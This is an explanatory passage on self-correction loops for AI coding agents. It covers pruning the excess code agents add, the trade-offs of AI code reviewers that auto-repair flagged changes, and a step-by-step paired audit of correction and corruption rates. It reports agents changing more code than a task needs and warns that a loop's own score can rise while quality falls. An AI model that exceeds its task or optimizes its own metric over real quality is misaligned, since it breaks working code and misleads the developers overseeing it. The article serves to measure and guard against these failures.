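When an agent changes too much code, the system can try to remove the excess. Goel and colleagues tested two ways to do this on patches that already solved their tasks. Test-based pruning removes blocks one at a time, as in their measurement of unnecessary code, but reruns only the tests the agent could see, which are its own and those already in the project. If those tests still pass, the block is a candidate for removal. In a self-audit, the agent reviews its own changes and identifies what isn't needed. The researchers then used the official tests, which the agent never saw, to determine which blocks were unnecessary.

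| Method | Share of unneeded code found | Share of its selections that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based pruning | 67% | 46% |
| Self-audit | 36% | 66% |

For every 100 unneeded blocks, pruning would find 67 but also remove about 78 needed ones. The self-audit would find about 36 and wrongly select about 18 needed ones.

All the patches solved their tasks before pruning, and 89% still did afterward. Because losing a needed block makes the official tests fail, the wrongly removed blocks must have been concentrated in the other 11%. An 11% corruption rate is far too high for an automatic step whose only benefit is tidier code. It would be safer to show the candidate blocks to a reviewer, or to remove only those that both methods select, though Goel and colleagues' figures don't show how well such a combination would work.

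### Code reviewers that stay quiet

Companies that use AI to review code have to decide how many missed bugs to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. There is little public evidence about their choices. Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the investment company Wealthfront tuned its AI reviewer to make no comment on most proposed changes. It also describes Bugbot, a reviewer from the coding-software company Cursor, which can start an agent to fix a problem it has flagged, even if no test has failed.

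According to the article, Cursor reports that the resolution rate of its code reviewer, Bugbot, rose from 52% to 76% over six months. Cursor also claims that Bugbot now catches more bugs with fewer false positives, but it didn't publish how it measured this. If the resolution rate is the share of flagged problems that developers fix, it indicates whether they find the comments useful. It doesn't measure how many bugs Bugbot misses, and it could rise if Bugbot reported only the most obvious ones.

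Flagging nothing can still be the better policy, especially when fixes are automatic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug, and automatic repair breaks a third of the correct changes it touches.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught | Sound changes flagged | Sound changes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of bugs, flags 10% of sound changes | 40 | 95 | about 32 |
| Catches 50% of bugs, flags 1% of sound changes | 25 | about 10 | about 3 |

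The first reviewer leaves only about eight more changes working than before, even if it repairs every bug it catches. The second leaves about 22 more, despite missing half the bugs. If a person reads every comment before anything changes, the first reviewer may be better, because a false alarm then takes some time to read but breaks nothing.

### How to audit a loop

All of these choices depend on the loop's correction and corruption rates in its own setting. Reitich's method, a paired audit, grades each output before and after revision. In practice, an audit could work like this:

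1. **Log both versions.** Save every output before and after revision, along with the model version, the prompt, the reason for the revision and the version the loop kept.
2. **Grade them independently.** Use people, or tests that the loop never sees. The loop's own score can improve while quality falls.
3. **Include known-good cases.** Run the loop on outputs that are already right and count how many it spoils. These should come from the same system, because models may judge their own work differently from other people's.
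4. **Include known errors.** Count how many the loop repairs, using real past mistakes rather than planted ones, which may be easier to notice.
5. **Estimate the starting accuracy separately.** Take a random sample of ordinary outputs, since a test set with extra errors would make revision look more useful than it is.
6. **Compare the alternatives.** Check the loop against keeping the original and against a fresh attempt, and calculate the rates separately for each kind of task.

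Estimating the corruption rate takes the most data. If the loop spoils none of 300 known-good cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. Suppose instead that it spoils six of the 300 and repairs 40 of 100 known errors, and that 95% of ordinary outputs start out right. At a corruption rate of 2%, the loop must correct 38% of errors to break even, so 40% looks just good enough. But six spoiled cases out of 300 are consistent with a true corruption rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the break-even correction rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 82%. It makes sense to test more known-good cases before letting the loop change anything by itself.

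Developers should repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt, the checker or the mix of tasks changes, because even switching to a more accurate model can make a helpful self-correction loop harmful.
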